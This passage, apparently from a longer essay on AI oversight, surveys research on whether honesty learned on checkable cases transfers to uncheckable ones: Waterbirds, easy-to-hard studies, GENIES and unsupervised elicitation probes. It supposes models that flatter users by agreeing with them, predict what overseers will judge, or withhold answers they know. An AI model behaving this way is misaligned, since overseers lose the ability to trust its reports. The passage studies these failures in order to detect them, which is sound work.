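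The bound is usually even less informative than this, because the distance is large whenever the two sets are easy to tell apart. Counting lines, for example, is enough to distinguish a twenty-line program from one with a hundred thousand lines. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a lower limit on the distance by training a classifier to distinguish source cases from target cases, which needs no labels for the task itself. If a classifier of the kind in question can do this perfectly, ½d is 1 and the bound permits an error rate of 100%.

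Their own test used product reviews, with clothing as the target. When the source was books or DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½, so the bound did not guarantee better accuracy than chance. More distant sources still led to more errors, so the distance may help an overseer choose between sets of checkable cases, even if it provides no guarantee for any of them.

The other difficulty is λ, which includes an error rate on the target and so cannot be estimated without the missing labels. Ben-David and colleagues ignored it in their experiment because they judged it negligible. That is reasonable for product reviews, since words of praise mean much the same whatever the product. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) surveys several bounds of this family and finds that each has a term that cannot be estimated without target labels.

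Training a model's internal features until no classifier can separate the two sets reduces the distance between them but can increase λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a case where the best possible rule had a much higher combined error on features trained this way than on those of an ordinary pretrained image network. The features that distinguish the long program from short ones may be the same ones that reveal the fault at line 40,000.

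### Waterbirds

In a well-known early study of shortcut features, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and put them on new backgrounds to make a dataset called Waterbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 images showed a waterbird on land.

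An ordinary image network learned to classify every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, weighting each combination of bird and background as in training, but its accuracy on the worst combination was only 60.0%. The network had probably relied on the background for most of the training images and memorized the exceptions. So a few counterexamples in the training data may not stop a model from relying on a shortcut, even if it classifies all of them correctly.

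Sagawa and colleagues then trained networks to reduce the error on whichever combination had the highest error. This raised the lowest score to 76.9%. Adding a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting every image, raised it to 84.6%, and stopping training early instead raised it to 86.0%. In ordinary training, the same penalty reduced the lowest score to 21.3%, because the network could no longer fit every image and fit the common ones at the expense of the rare ones.

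This method needs training images labelled by combination, including some examples of the rare combinations. It also depends on the rare examples staying the same. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group of Waterbirds, most existing methods became notably less accurate on the worst group. Overseer-prediction has no checkable counterexamples, so the overseer has nothing like the 56 images to give more weight.

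### Agreeing with the user

In another invented example, the shortcut is to agree with the user. Each yes-or-no question comes with the user's opinion, which is right in 95% of checked cases and 50% of unchecked ones. Such a gap is plausible because when the overseer can check an answer, the user often can too, and may already have done so.

Suppose the model knows every answer. It ignores what it knows and agrees with the user on a share s of questions, chosen at random, and answers honestly on the others. On new questions, its accuracy is:

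- on checkable cases: 1 − 0.05s
- on uncheckable cases: 1 − 0.5s

A model that always agrees scores 95% on the checkable cases and 50% on the uncheckable ones. A model that agrees on 40% of questions scores 98% and 80%. Each percentage point of error on the checkable cases corresponds to ten percentage points on the uncheckable cases.

The overseer would learn more from the questions on which the user was wrong than from the overall score of 98%. A new set of 1,000 checkable questions contains about 50 such questions, and a model with s = 0.4 gets about 30 of them right. Fifty questions give only a rough estimate of s, with a 95% range of about 0.26 to 0.54, so the accuracy on uncheckable cases could be from 73% to 87%.

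The overseer could also reweight the training set so that users are right half the time, giving each question with a wrong user a weight of 10 and every other question a weight of about 0.5. A model that always agrees with the user would then score 50% instead of 95%. This works because the user's opinion is recorded and some of the checked users were wrong.

But the overseer would have to know that 50% is the right target. If users were right on only 20% of the unchecked questions, the model with s = 0.4 would score 68% there, and the overseer could not learn this from the checked data. The model might also agree with users more often on harder questions, and then even a perfect estimate of s from the checkable cases would be too low for the unchecked ones.

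### When the share of exceptions differs

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, work out what happens when exceptions to a shortcut, such as waterbirds on land, are more common in one dataset than in another. In their setup, a weak model (the teacher) learns from labeled examples and then labels new examples for a stronger model (the student). Earlier experiments had found that the student can outperform the teacher. The exceptions, which Liu and colleagues call the minority, make up a share η_ℓ of the teacher's labeled data and η_u of the unlabeled data on which the student trains.

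Their theory covers models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features, with very large samples. The formulas are simplest when the teacher and student represent the shortcut in unrelated ways, the student has plenty of data, and half the test cases are exceptions. Apart from a common factor, the expected errors are then:

- teacher: p + (0.5 − η_ℓ)²M
- student: 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)²M

Here p is at least 2 and grows with the number of dimensions that the teacher uses for the shortcut, while M measures how well the teacher's features separate the minority from the majority. If the two shares are equal, the student's second term disappears and the student always does better than the teacher. If η_ℓ is 0.4 and η_u is 0.1, the teacher's error is p + 0.01M and the student's is 1 + 0.09M, so the student does worse whenever M is greater than 12.5(p − 1). Adding unlabeled data does not change that.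 The student's advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference between the shares grows, with exceptions when the two models represent the shortcut in similar ways.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four image benchmarks, including Waterbirds, with ten pairs of models on each. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, giving the student a larger share of minority examples increased its advantage in average accuracy in 36 of 40 cases. When the teacher had learned from the original skewed data, the same change reduced the advantage in 32 of 40. Balanced data therefore helps the student only sometimes, and the effect seems to depend on whether it matches the teacher's data.

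As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on only the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that penalizes it less for confidently disagreeing with the teacher. This doesn't require anyone to identify the exceptions. It improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of model, benchmark and setting, with a mean relative improvement between 4.32% and 11.73% depending on the benchmark. However, they chose the size of the confident subset by searching over several values, and any separate validation data came from balanced images with known labels, which an overseer doesn't have for the uncheckable cases.

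Applying these results to honesty means reading "labeled" as "checkable" and "unlabeled" as "uncheckable", which is an interpretation. The unlabeled images were no harder for a person to judge than the labeled ones, and the experimenters knew all the answers. Liu and colleagues also point out that in practice people can control the minority share when they collect unlabeled data. An overseer cannot control the share of questions on which the user is wrong, because identifying those questions requires the missing answers. The results still give a reason to test whether honesty transfers less well as the reliability of a shortcut differs more between the two sets.

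### What can be measured without the missing labels

An overseer who has only the questions and the model's answers can still measure something about each of the five properties:

| Property | What the overseer can measure | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Length, number of parts, how often the model changes its answer when asked again | Whether the model knows the answer |
| Subject and type of question | The share of each in both sets | Whether the same rule gives honest answers to all of them |
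| Balance of answers | How often the model gives each answer | How often each answer is true |
| Shortcut feature | How often it is present, and how often the model's answer changes when someone edits it | How often it coincides with the truth |

Editing the feature is probably the most useful of these. If the model changes its answer when the user's stated opinion changes from yes to no, it relies on that opinion, and the overseer can tell this without knowing the true answer. A model that keeps its answer may still be following another rival rule.

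The overseer can also train two models in different ways and count how often they disagree on the uncheckable cases. Suppose both models answer every checkable case correctly but disagree on 30% of the other yes-or-no questions. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so at least one has an error rate of 15% or more on those questions. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the models are right, because both might be predicting what the overseer would say.

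Later events can sometimes stand in for labels, as cardiovascular events did for the untested heart patients. A program's crash reports could do the same, although some faults never cause a crash and some crashes have other causes.

Without such a substitute, the overseer can calculate the best and worst cases. For loans that officers refused but the AI system would have approved, D'Amour describes assuming first that every borrower repays and then that every borrower defaults. If a model gets all 600 checkable questions right, its accuracy on the full 1,000 is between 60% and 100%. Narrowing that range requires more labels or an assumption about the other 400.

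## Testing transfer from easy cases to hard ones

One kind of held-out test uses difficulty to decide which answers to hide. An experimenter trains a model on easy questions and tests it on hard ones. If the training works on the hard questions too, researchers call the result easy-to-hard generalization. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of hardness, such as school grade, and use it to pick out easy and hard questions.
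2. Train one copy of a model on easy questions with correct labels.
3. Train a second copy on the same number of hard questions with correct labels, and leave a third copy untrained.
4. Score all three copies on other hard questions.

The untrained copy gives a lower bound, and the copy trained on hard questions shows roughly what the model could do if the overseer could check everything. Christiano preferred nearly the same comparison for his French experiment, but with categories of questions instead of levels of difficulty.

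Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, turn the three scores into a single number, the share of the supervision gap recovered:

share recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

Each term is a score on the hard test questions. Suppose the untrained copy scores 50, the copy trained on easy questions 68, and the copy trained on hard ones 70. The share recovered is (68 − 50) / (70 − 50) = 18/20, or 90%. A share of 0% would mean that training on easy questions did not raise the score, and 100% would mean that it raised the score as much as training on hard ones.

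The share depends heavily on the lower bound. If the untrained copy had scored 66, the same 68 and 70 would give a share of 2/4, or 50%. Small errors also matter more when the gap is small. If each trained copy's score could be off by one point, the 90% could be anywhere from 81% to 100%, and the 50% anywhere from 20% to 100%. So readers need the three scores as well as the share.

### Seven measures of hardness

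Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions: ARC (school science, grades 3 to 8), part of MMLU (high-school and college science and mathematics), StrategyQA (yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts) and GSM8K (grade-school word problems). They measured hardness in seven ways, though no set of questions had the data for all seven:

- the school grade or education level of the question;
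- an expert's rating from 1 to 3;
- the kind of thinking required, from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument;
- the number of words in the question;
- the number of characters in the answer;
- the number of reasoning steps;
- how hard the question is for other models to learn, based on the probability they give the right answer after training on increasing amounts of data.

Models did worse on harder questions by every measure of difficulty, but the measures were only weakly correlated with each other. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hase said one reason is that the expert rating is designed to rank questions within a grade level, because teachers want every exam to have some easier and some harder questions. The rating therefore has little to do with the grade level itself. More generally, a question can require difficult reasoning about familiar facts or simple reasoning about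 obscure ones.

Programs can also be hard to check in different ways. A long program may have an obvious fault, while a short one may have a fault that only a cryptography specialist would notice. An overseer who tests transfer from short programs to long ones therefore learns little about transfer from ordinary faults to specialized ones. Hase tried to work out which kind of hardness mattered most for transfer, but drew no confident conclusion because the subject, the dataset and the other measures of hardness often changed together.

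### What easy labels recovered

The main experiments used Llama-2-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. Hase and colleagues trained it in three ways. They put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which doesn't change the weights; they trained a linear probe on the model's activations; and they fine-tuned a small set of added weights. The probe and the fine-tuning used only 160 examples, to leave enough hard questions for the test.

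When the examples were given in the prompt, easy ones recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on all six human measures of hardness. On ARC and MMLU, easy examples did as well as hard ones. The other training methods gave similar results, except that fine-tuning on easy GSM8K problems transferred less well to hard ones. On MMLU, the share of the gap recovered stayed near 100% for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

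Transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On college questions, high-school examples did as well as college examples, but eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%. Surprisingly, ten third-grade science questions still helped a model with college physics.

Training on easy questions can work better than training on hard ones, because labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes. When Hase and colleagues assumed that a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, spending the budget on easy labels gave the higher score on hard questions more often than spending it on hard labels did. They also added errors to the labels, at twice the rate for hard questions, and easy labels gave better results once 10% of them and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Such rates are plausible, since experts get at least 28% of the questions wrong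 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Clean labels have a further advantage in training for honesty, because systematic mistakes reward a model for predicting what the overseer will judge correct.

### Training a judge instead of a solver

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to score proposed solutions to easy problems, then used this evaluator to help another model with hard ones. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. Levels 1 to 3 counted as easy, and 4 and 5 as hard. The evaluator learned from labels on individual steps of a solution and, in some versions, from labels on the final answer as well.

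One way to use such an evaluator is to have the solver write many solutions and take a vote weighted by the evaluator's scores. A 34-billion-parameter solver and an evaluator of the same size, both trained only on easy problems, reached 52.5% on 500 test problems from all difficulty levels, using 1,024 solutions per problem. With an unweighted vote over 256 solutions, solvers of that size trained only on easy problems had reached at most 46.0%. Weighted voting had a larger advantage over unweighted voting on the harder problems.

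Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. This let them train on hard problems without knowing the answers. A 7-billion-weight solver then reached 34.0%, which beat the previous best reinforcement-learning result of 33.0%, from a model trained on all five levels. The scores by level are less impressive:

| Training of the 7-billion-weight solver | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
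|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on levels 1–3 | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Fine-tuning on levels 1–5 | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| Levels 1–3, then rewards for correct final answers to easy problems | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| Levels 1–3, then rewards on all problems, using the evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |

Judging from the percentages, 262 of the 500 test problems were hard. Between the first row and the last, the solver gained 23 correct answers on easy problems and only 3 on hard ones. Another reinforcement-learning method reached the same 34.0% when trained on easy problems alone, but its score on levels 4 and 5 fell from 16.0% to 10.7% when it also trained on the hard problems. The evidence that judging transfers therefore comes mostly from the voting results and a similar experiment with programs. In that experiment, an evaluator trained on introductory exercises chose the best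 of 16 programs for each task, which raised a 34-billion-weight model's success rate on interview-level tasks from 3.3% with a single attempt to 10.7%.

There are good reasons to expect judging to transfer better than solving. Multiplying two primes to check a factorization is much easier than finding them. A long solution to a hard problem may consist of steps that each resemble a step in an easy problem, and the judge is given those steps. A judge can also help without being very accurate. Suppose a solver writes ten solutions, of which three reach the right answer, four agree on the same wrong answer, and the rest are scattered. An unweighted vote picks the wrong answer. If votes are weighted by the judge's scores, which average 0.6 for right solutions and 0.4 for wrong ones, the right answer wins by 1.8 to 1.6.

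These reasons apply less well to the claim that a long program has no faults, which gives a judge no steps to check.

Judging also gets worse as problems get harder. *ProcessBench* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2024) tested evaluators on 3,400 solutions in which human experts had marked the first mistake, if any. Existing evaluators that scored individual steps typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that, across four sets of increasingly hard problems, the share of flawed solutions in which an evaluator trained on human labels found the first mistake fell from 53.1% to 29.8%. The evaluator still recognized 86.1% of correct solutions in the hardest set, so the decline was mainly in finding mistakes.

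Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 general-purpose models as judges of solutions, without training them to judge. On harder problems the judges accepted fewer correct solutions, partly because they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. This weakens the argument that judging is easier than solving. The judges also missed more errors when the solver was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from a small Llama model, but only 17% of those from the more capable Qwen3-32B. Strong solvers tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, rather than contradict themselves as weak solvers often do. A judge that works on today's solver may therefore fail on a better one, even if the problems stay the same.

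### Later results on difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, directly challenge the optimistic findings. They based difficulty on published results from more than 4,000 language models for each of six benchmarks. Their method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, chosen to fit the results as well as possible under the formula

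P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Researchers sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion weights on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models ended up worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest group did well on neighboring groups, but its performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range onward.

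Part of the disagreement comes from what the two teams measured. Kordi and colleagues report the gain over the untrained model, rather than how much of the gap between that model and one trained on hard questions was closed. On ARC, training on any group made almost no difference, so there was little gap for training on easy labels to close.

The teams also measured different kinds of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty had little or no correlation with difficulty for models on most benchmarks. Even the number of reasoning steps, which correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, correlated at only −0.08 on MATH. Both kinds matter for honesty, because difficulty for people determines whether the overseer can check an answer, while difficulty for the model determines whether it has the right answer to report. The best test of honesty uses questions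 that are hard for people and easy for the model, since poor results on questions that are hard for the model may just show that it doesn't know the answers.

That explanation doesn't account for the cases where a model trained on one level of difficulty scored below the untrained model. The trained model might have learned a rule that works only at that level, or the fine-tuning might have damaged abilities it had before.

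Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, attribute some of the conflicting results to the amount of training data. They found that the best difficulty to train on rises as the dataset grows. With few examples, a model trained on very hard problems fails to learn even those problems well. With many examples, a model gains little more from easy problems, and the main limit becomes how much they differ from the hard test problems. In an experiment with artificial arithmetic problems, training on easy ones improved scores on easy tests and lowered them on hard tests. Hase and colleagues used at most a few hundred examples, which may have favored easy data.

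Reinforcement learning has produced similarly mixed results:

- Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, rewarded Qwen models for solving simple versions of mathematical problems. The models improved on versions of medium complexity but gained little on the most complex.
- *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compares models trained on each of five levels of difficulty. Those trained on easier levels did not generalize upward, and those trained on the two hardest levels did best overall.
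- *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports more encouraging results on planning tasks. Every training method except plain fine-tuning helped Qwen models with harder tasks after training on easier ones. But when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, there was almost no transfer, and sometimes training made performance worse.

Training on a mix of difficulty levels seems to help. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), models solved problems of a complexity missing from their training, provided the training included simple examples. Training on only very simple examples failed, as did training on only complex ones. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports a similar result for distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model. Training on only very easy or only very hard mathematics generally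 gave worse results than a varied mixture. An overseer should therefore probably train on the hardest cases they can still check reliably, along with the easy ones.

All of these models may have picked up some of the harder skills in pretraining. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, tested a skill that their model lacked entirely, which was writing programs in a small specialized language for transforming grids of numbers. They measured difficulty by how many levels deep a program nested its operations. After training that included 250 two-level examples, the model solved 33.6% of new two-level tasks in at least one of 64 attempts, but only 2.2% of three-level tasks. Reinforcement learning did not extend its ability to more deeply nested programs.

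The two-level examples also had to rule out simpler solutions. With 100 of them, the model solved 18.3% of new two-level tasks when no one-level program could do the job and the sample inputs and outputs made that clear. The figure fell to 6.9% when the samples were chosen carelessly, and to under 1% when a one-level program could do the job. Similarly, a set of checked programs could fail to teach honesty if a simpler rule explains every label.

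As of late 2026, the evidence supports transfer from easy examples to moderately harder ones when the model already has the skill from pretraining. It does not support relying on easy examples to teach harder skills, or relying on transfer across very large gaps in difficulty. Most of these experiments used open models with up to about 70 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the best current models.

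### Is the recovered skill honesty?

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, Hase (2024) suggested that scalable oversight "may be easier than previously thought". That is a reasonable reading of the scores, but extending it to honesty about things nobody can check requires several further assumptions.

People had already labeled every hard question, so a model that predicted an expert's conclusions could score as well as an honest one. The results do count against some narrower rules, such as answering as a third-grade teacher would, because a model following that rule should have done badly on college questions. But the model had little reason to adopt such a rule, since someone who answers ten third-grade questions correctly may also know more advanced material.

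The test questions may also have been in the pretraining data, so Hase and colleagues said they could not be certain the models were generalizing instead of repeating memorized answers. Easy examples might then have helped mainly by prompting the model to recall those answers, which would not work for the program of a hundred thousand lines because there are no existing answers to recall. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) adds that earlier tests may have been overoptimistic because they used idealized datasets.

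Even on new questions, a higher score would not show that the model is honest. In the example with scores of 50, 68 and 70, the model trained on easy questions gets 32 out of 100 wrong. If it knows the answers to only 2 of those 32 questions, at most 2 of its errors are dishonest, but if it knows the answers to 22, as many as 22 could be. The share recovered is 90% in both cases. Comparing it with the model trained on hard questions doesn't help to tell the two cases apart, because that model may be withholding answers too.

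Hase said on AXRP that easy examples bring out skills the model learned in pretraining. To find out how, his team tried trivial questions, such as the usual color of the sky. He roughly estimates that these produced half the benefit of the easy training questions. He thinks the model needs to be steered toward both truthful answers and the subject, such as college biology. But the trivial questions also show the model the format of the task, so some of their benefit may come from that rather than from truthfulness. Repeating the test with false answers to the same questions would help separate the two effects.

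He also reported that longer training on easy questions generally kept improving scores on hard ones. In weak-to-strong training, where a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, stopping early seemed to matter. If honesty were just one of many rules a model passes through as it fits the easy labels, further training should eventually have moved it to a different rule and lowered its scores on hard questions. Scores generally did not fall, which is modest evidence that the labels favored a rule that also works on hard questions, at least for these subjects.

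Hase finds the results promising for a system that is already competent and only needs steering. He is more cautious about tasks that are new to the model, because neural networks have often failed to combine familiar skills correctly. When the interviewer asked about an AI that cooperates only when it serves some other goal, Hase agreed that learning human values might differ from learning biology. Pretraining pushes a model in many ways to learn facts about the world, but it is less clear that it pushes a model to adopt people's values. He would like to see the same kind of test for values and thinks the results might be worse.

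## Testing transfer when a misleading feature is present

In most easy-to-hard tests, nothing in the question points away from the right answer. Real uncheckable cases may be less tidy. A long program might come with a confident note from the engineer who wrote it, and a model could learn to repeat the note instead of reporting what it detects in the code. An experimenter can test for this by planting a misleading feature in a held-out test:

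1. Take cases with known answers, such as short programs, and choose a feature that the model readily notices, such as a note in which an engineer says that the program works or that it doesn't.
2. In the training examples, make the note match the truth, or leave it out.
3. In the test examples, break the link by making the note right only half the time, or always wrong.
4. Score the test cases where the note is right separately from those where it is wrong.

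The separate scores help to distinguish a model that follows the note from one that doesn't know the answer. Suppose the model follows the note on a share s of the programs, chosen at random, and judges the code on the others with accuracy a. Its accuracy is then:

- where the note is right: s + (1 − s)a
- where the note is wrong: (1 − s)a

The difference between the two scores is s, the share of programs on which the model follows the note. If the model scores 90% and 60%, it follows the note on 30% of programs, and its accuracy on the rest of the programs is 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. A model that ignored the note and was right 75% of the time would have the same overall score, but it would score 75% on both groups.

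If the test notes are always wrong, a model that always follows them is easy to detect because it scores 0%. But a model that always contradicts them scores 100% without looking at the code. Notes that are right half the time avoid this problem, because both models then score 50%.

Running the same test without the note shows how much the note lowers accuracy. As in easy-to-hard tests, the experimenter also needs a copy of the model trained on correct labels for cases like those in the test.

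### GENIES

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) assembled an early collection of such tests in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. It contains 69 distribution shifts, each of which pairs one kind of training data with a different kind of test data. They fine-tuned LLaMA models, which are now far out of date, as reward models. A reward model scores responses and can stand in for the overseer in reinforcement learning. The models had to choose which of two responses followed an instruction better, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

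Some of the shifts were just large changes of subject or difficulty, and the models handled many of these well. After training on programming problems, the largest LLaMA, with about 30 billion weights, answered US history questions with 87% of the accuracy it could reach when trained on US history itself, a ratio called "elicitation". Training on easy Raven puzzles, which ask for the missing piece of a pattern, gave 75% on much harder ones. Clymer and colleagues report this figure once as accuracy and once as elicitation, but the two are probably close, since most of the achievable accuracies were near 100%.

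Other shifts tested for specific wrong rules. The results were much worse, even for models trained on the same subjects:

| Training data | What the test required | Accuracy | Achievable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Preferring the truth to a common misconception | 59% | 94% |
| Programming | Preferring a wrong answer when the instruction asks for one | 42% | 95% |
| Mathematics | Following the instruction despite a reward offered for disobeying | 46% | 92% |
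| Raven puzzles | Avoiding the tempting wrong answer to a trick question | 13% | 100% |
| Raven puzzles | Not going along with a user's mistake | 94% | 97% |

The first row is closest to the question about honesty. A model trained on programs did well on history but was not far above chance when a false belief was popular. The second row shows a failure to follow instructions rather than a failure of honesty, because a model that always prefers the truth would also fail that test.

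Clymer and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with a simple rule that needs no fine-tuning: pick the response that the original model finds more probable as text. The fine-tuned model's choices matched this rule more often (70% of test examples) than they matched the correct answer (66%). One possible reason is that the more probable response was usually correct in training. But the rule's accuracy on the training data correlated only weakly (0.2) with how often the model and the rule made the same mistakes in testing. Clymer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning more easily picks up features that are common in pretraining, though they describe their evidence as weak.

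In one shift, the better response was always the shorter one in training and the longer one in testing. The model kept preferring short responses even when 10% of its training examples showed the opposite. It fit the training data almost perfectly, so it may have memorized the exceptions, as the image networks probably did with Waterbirds. In other shifts, 6 examples of the test kind among 650 completely changed the result.

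The 15 hardest and most varied shifts became the GENIES benchmark. The best of seven methods was Mass Mean Shift, which subtracts the average activations for bad responses from the average for good ones and judges new responses by the resulting direction. It improved on the simple rule by 12% of the achievable accuracy, while ordinary fine-tuning improved on it by 4%. The maximum possible improvement was about 48%. Mass Mean Shift still scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

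Even the 8-point gain should be read with caution. On the shift from short to long responses, Mass Mean Shift improved on the simple rule by 0.63 (as a share of achievable accuracy), while ordinary fine-tuning did not improve on it at all. But a randomly chosen direction also improved on the simple rule, by 0.52. Most of the gain on this shift came from no longer preferring short responses, and guessing would have produced that part of the gain too.

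### An easy set with labels and a hard set without

GENIES tested methods that learn from labels. Some methods try to use the uncheckable cases, which an overseer also has, but without labels. *Unsupervised elicitation* means drawing out what a model knows without any labels. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Callum Canavan, Aditya Shrivastava and colleagues tested unsupervised elicitation methods alongside easy-to-hard training.

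Each method could use a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with no later training, a hard set without labels, and a much easier labeled set of statements about which of two numbers is larger. The methods had no information about which features the experimenters had planted, how many hard examples were true, or whether every example had a true answer. The experimenters kept correct labels for a separate test set.

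All the methods gave each claim a score for truth, without letting the model write out any reasoning. The probes worked on pairs of prompts, one ending with the claim and "yes" and the other with the claim and "no":

| Method | Data used | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | None | Compares the model's probabilities for a positive and a negative answer |
| Bootstrapped prompt | Hard set | Puts the model's own earlier answers in the prompt as examples, several times over |
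| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Hard set | Trains a probe to give confident, opposite scores to the two prompts in a pair |
| Principal components (PCA) | Hard set | Uses the direction along which the differences between paired prompts vary most |
| Easy-trained probe | Easy set | Trains a probe on the labels |
| Mixed probe | Both | Trains one probe on the CCS objective and the easy labels together |
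| Ensemble | Hard set, sometimes both | Adds up the weighted scores of 128 or 256 probes |

Canavan and colleagues also ran prompts with random labels and probes with random directions as baselines, and trained probes on the correct hard labels to estimate the best achievable result.

An unsupervised probe separates claims into two groups but doesn't indicate which group is true. The experimenters chose whichever assignment gave the higher AUROC. This gave the probes an advantage that a real overseer could not, because calculating AUROC requires the correct labels.

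### A professor, some punctuation and a change of tense

For the first test, Canavan and colleagues took problems from GSM8K, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama model which solution was better. They favored one of the two, chosen at random, by adding a sentence saying that a professor had given the same answer, by adding or altering punctuation, or by putting the solution in the past or future tense.

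Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the misleading feature was the professor's agreement. With the changed punctuation, most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and with the changed tense, most stayed within 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more *salient*, meaning that the model represents it more prominently. This is plausible, but they infer the salience from the drop in accuracy, so they cannot also use the drop to confirm that salience caused it.

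Part of the loss may have another explanation. Professors are usually right about school arithmetic, so a model that is unsure of the answer has some reason to give weight to what a professor says. The model had no way to know that the experimenters had made this evidence worthless. Punctuation, by contrast, is not evidence about arithmetic. A planted feature therefore tests honesty better if it carries no real information, or if the experimenters state in the prompt that it is unreliable.

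The second test used features that were already in the data. LIAR, a set of political statements, has one label for whether each statement is factually correct and another, unrelated label for whether it leans left or right. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning better than the facts. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, the answers still matched the leaning better for every method except ensembles of PCA probes.

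Comments from news sites gave a similar result. Canavan and colleagues asked whether comments were sexually explicit, but for every method except the bootstrapped prompt, the answers matched the labels for toxicity at least as well as the labels for explicitness. In both datasets, asking about the intended property was usually not enough to get answers that followed it. The political test is also better evidence about salience than the professor test, because the reverse question showed separately that the methods could easily pick up political leaning.

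Probes trained without labels can learn a misleading feature instead of truth. CCS, which trains such probes, relies on the fact that if a claim is true, its opposite is false. But a professor who agrees with a claim also disagrees with its opposite, so a probe that tracks the professor's opinion fits the CCS objective just as well. An earlier paper, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), proves that arbitrary features can satisfy this consistency condition, and reports experiments in which unsupervised methods found the most prominent feature instead of knowledge.

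If the feature we want isn't prominent, these methods may not find it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and the unsupervised method did no better than guessing.

### When nearly every example has the same answer

When people cannot check a set of answers, they do not know what share are true, and it may be nearly all or almost none. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in an unlabeled GSM8K training set. Compared with balanced data, the CCS and PCA probes did much worse when every solution was correct, but about as well or better when every solution was incorrect.

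That second result is surprising because of how the researchers prepare the probes' data. They subtract the average activation for prompts ending in "yes" from the activation for each of those prompts, and do the same for "no". If every solution is incorrect, every "yes" is false and every "no" is true, so this step should remove the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the two words. The researchers do not explain why the probes still worked.

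A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands. Some were ordinary attempts to complete a task, and others secretly downloaded and ran a harmful program. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set. At 99% and 100%, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. That probe was not trained on the unbalanced data. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-weight Llama but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-weight model, where CCS had reached 0.75 with balanced data.

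The most encouraging result in the study is the AUROC of 0.87, because the probe had learned only from statements about numbers and could still usually tell harmful commands from safe ones. But given 99 safe sequences and one harmful one, a probe with that AUROC would rate about 13 of the safe ones as more suspicious than the harmful one. Two models are also too few to show that the method keeps improving with model size.

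The blog summary *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that the unsupervised methods did poorly on the commands even when the data was balanced, because of salient features such as answer length.

### Questions with no objective answer

An honest model should also report when it cannot settle a question. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as a view on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions scores in between. They measured this with the following ratio:

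relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Here Var(G) and μ_G are the variance and mean of the scores for mathematics, and Var(P) and μ_P are those for politics. If every opinion's score equals the mathematics mean, the ratio is 100%. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 50%.

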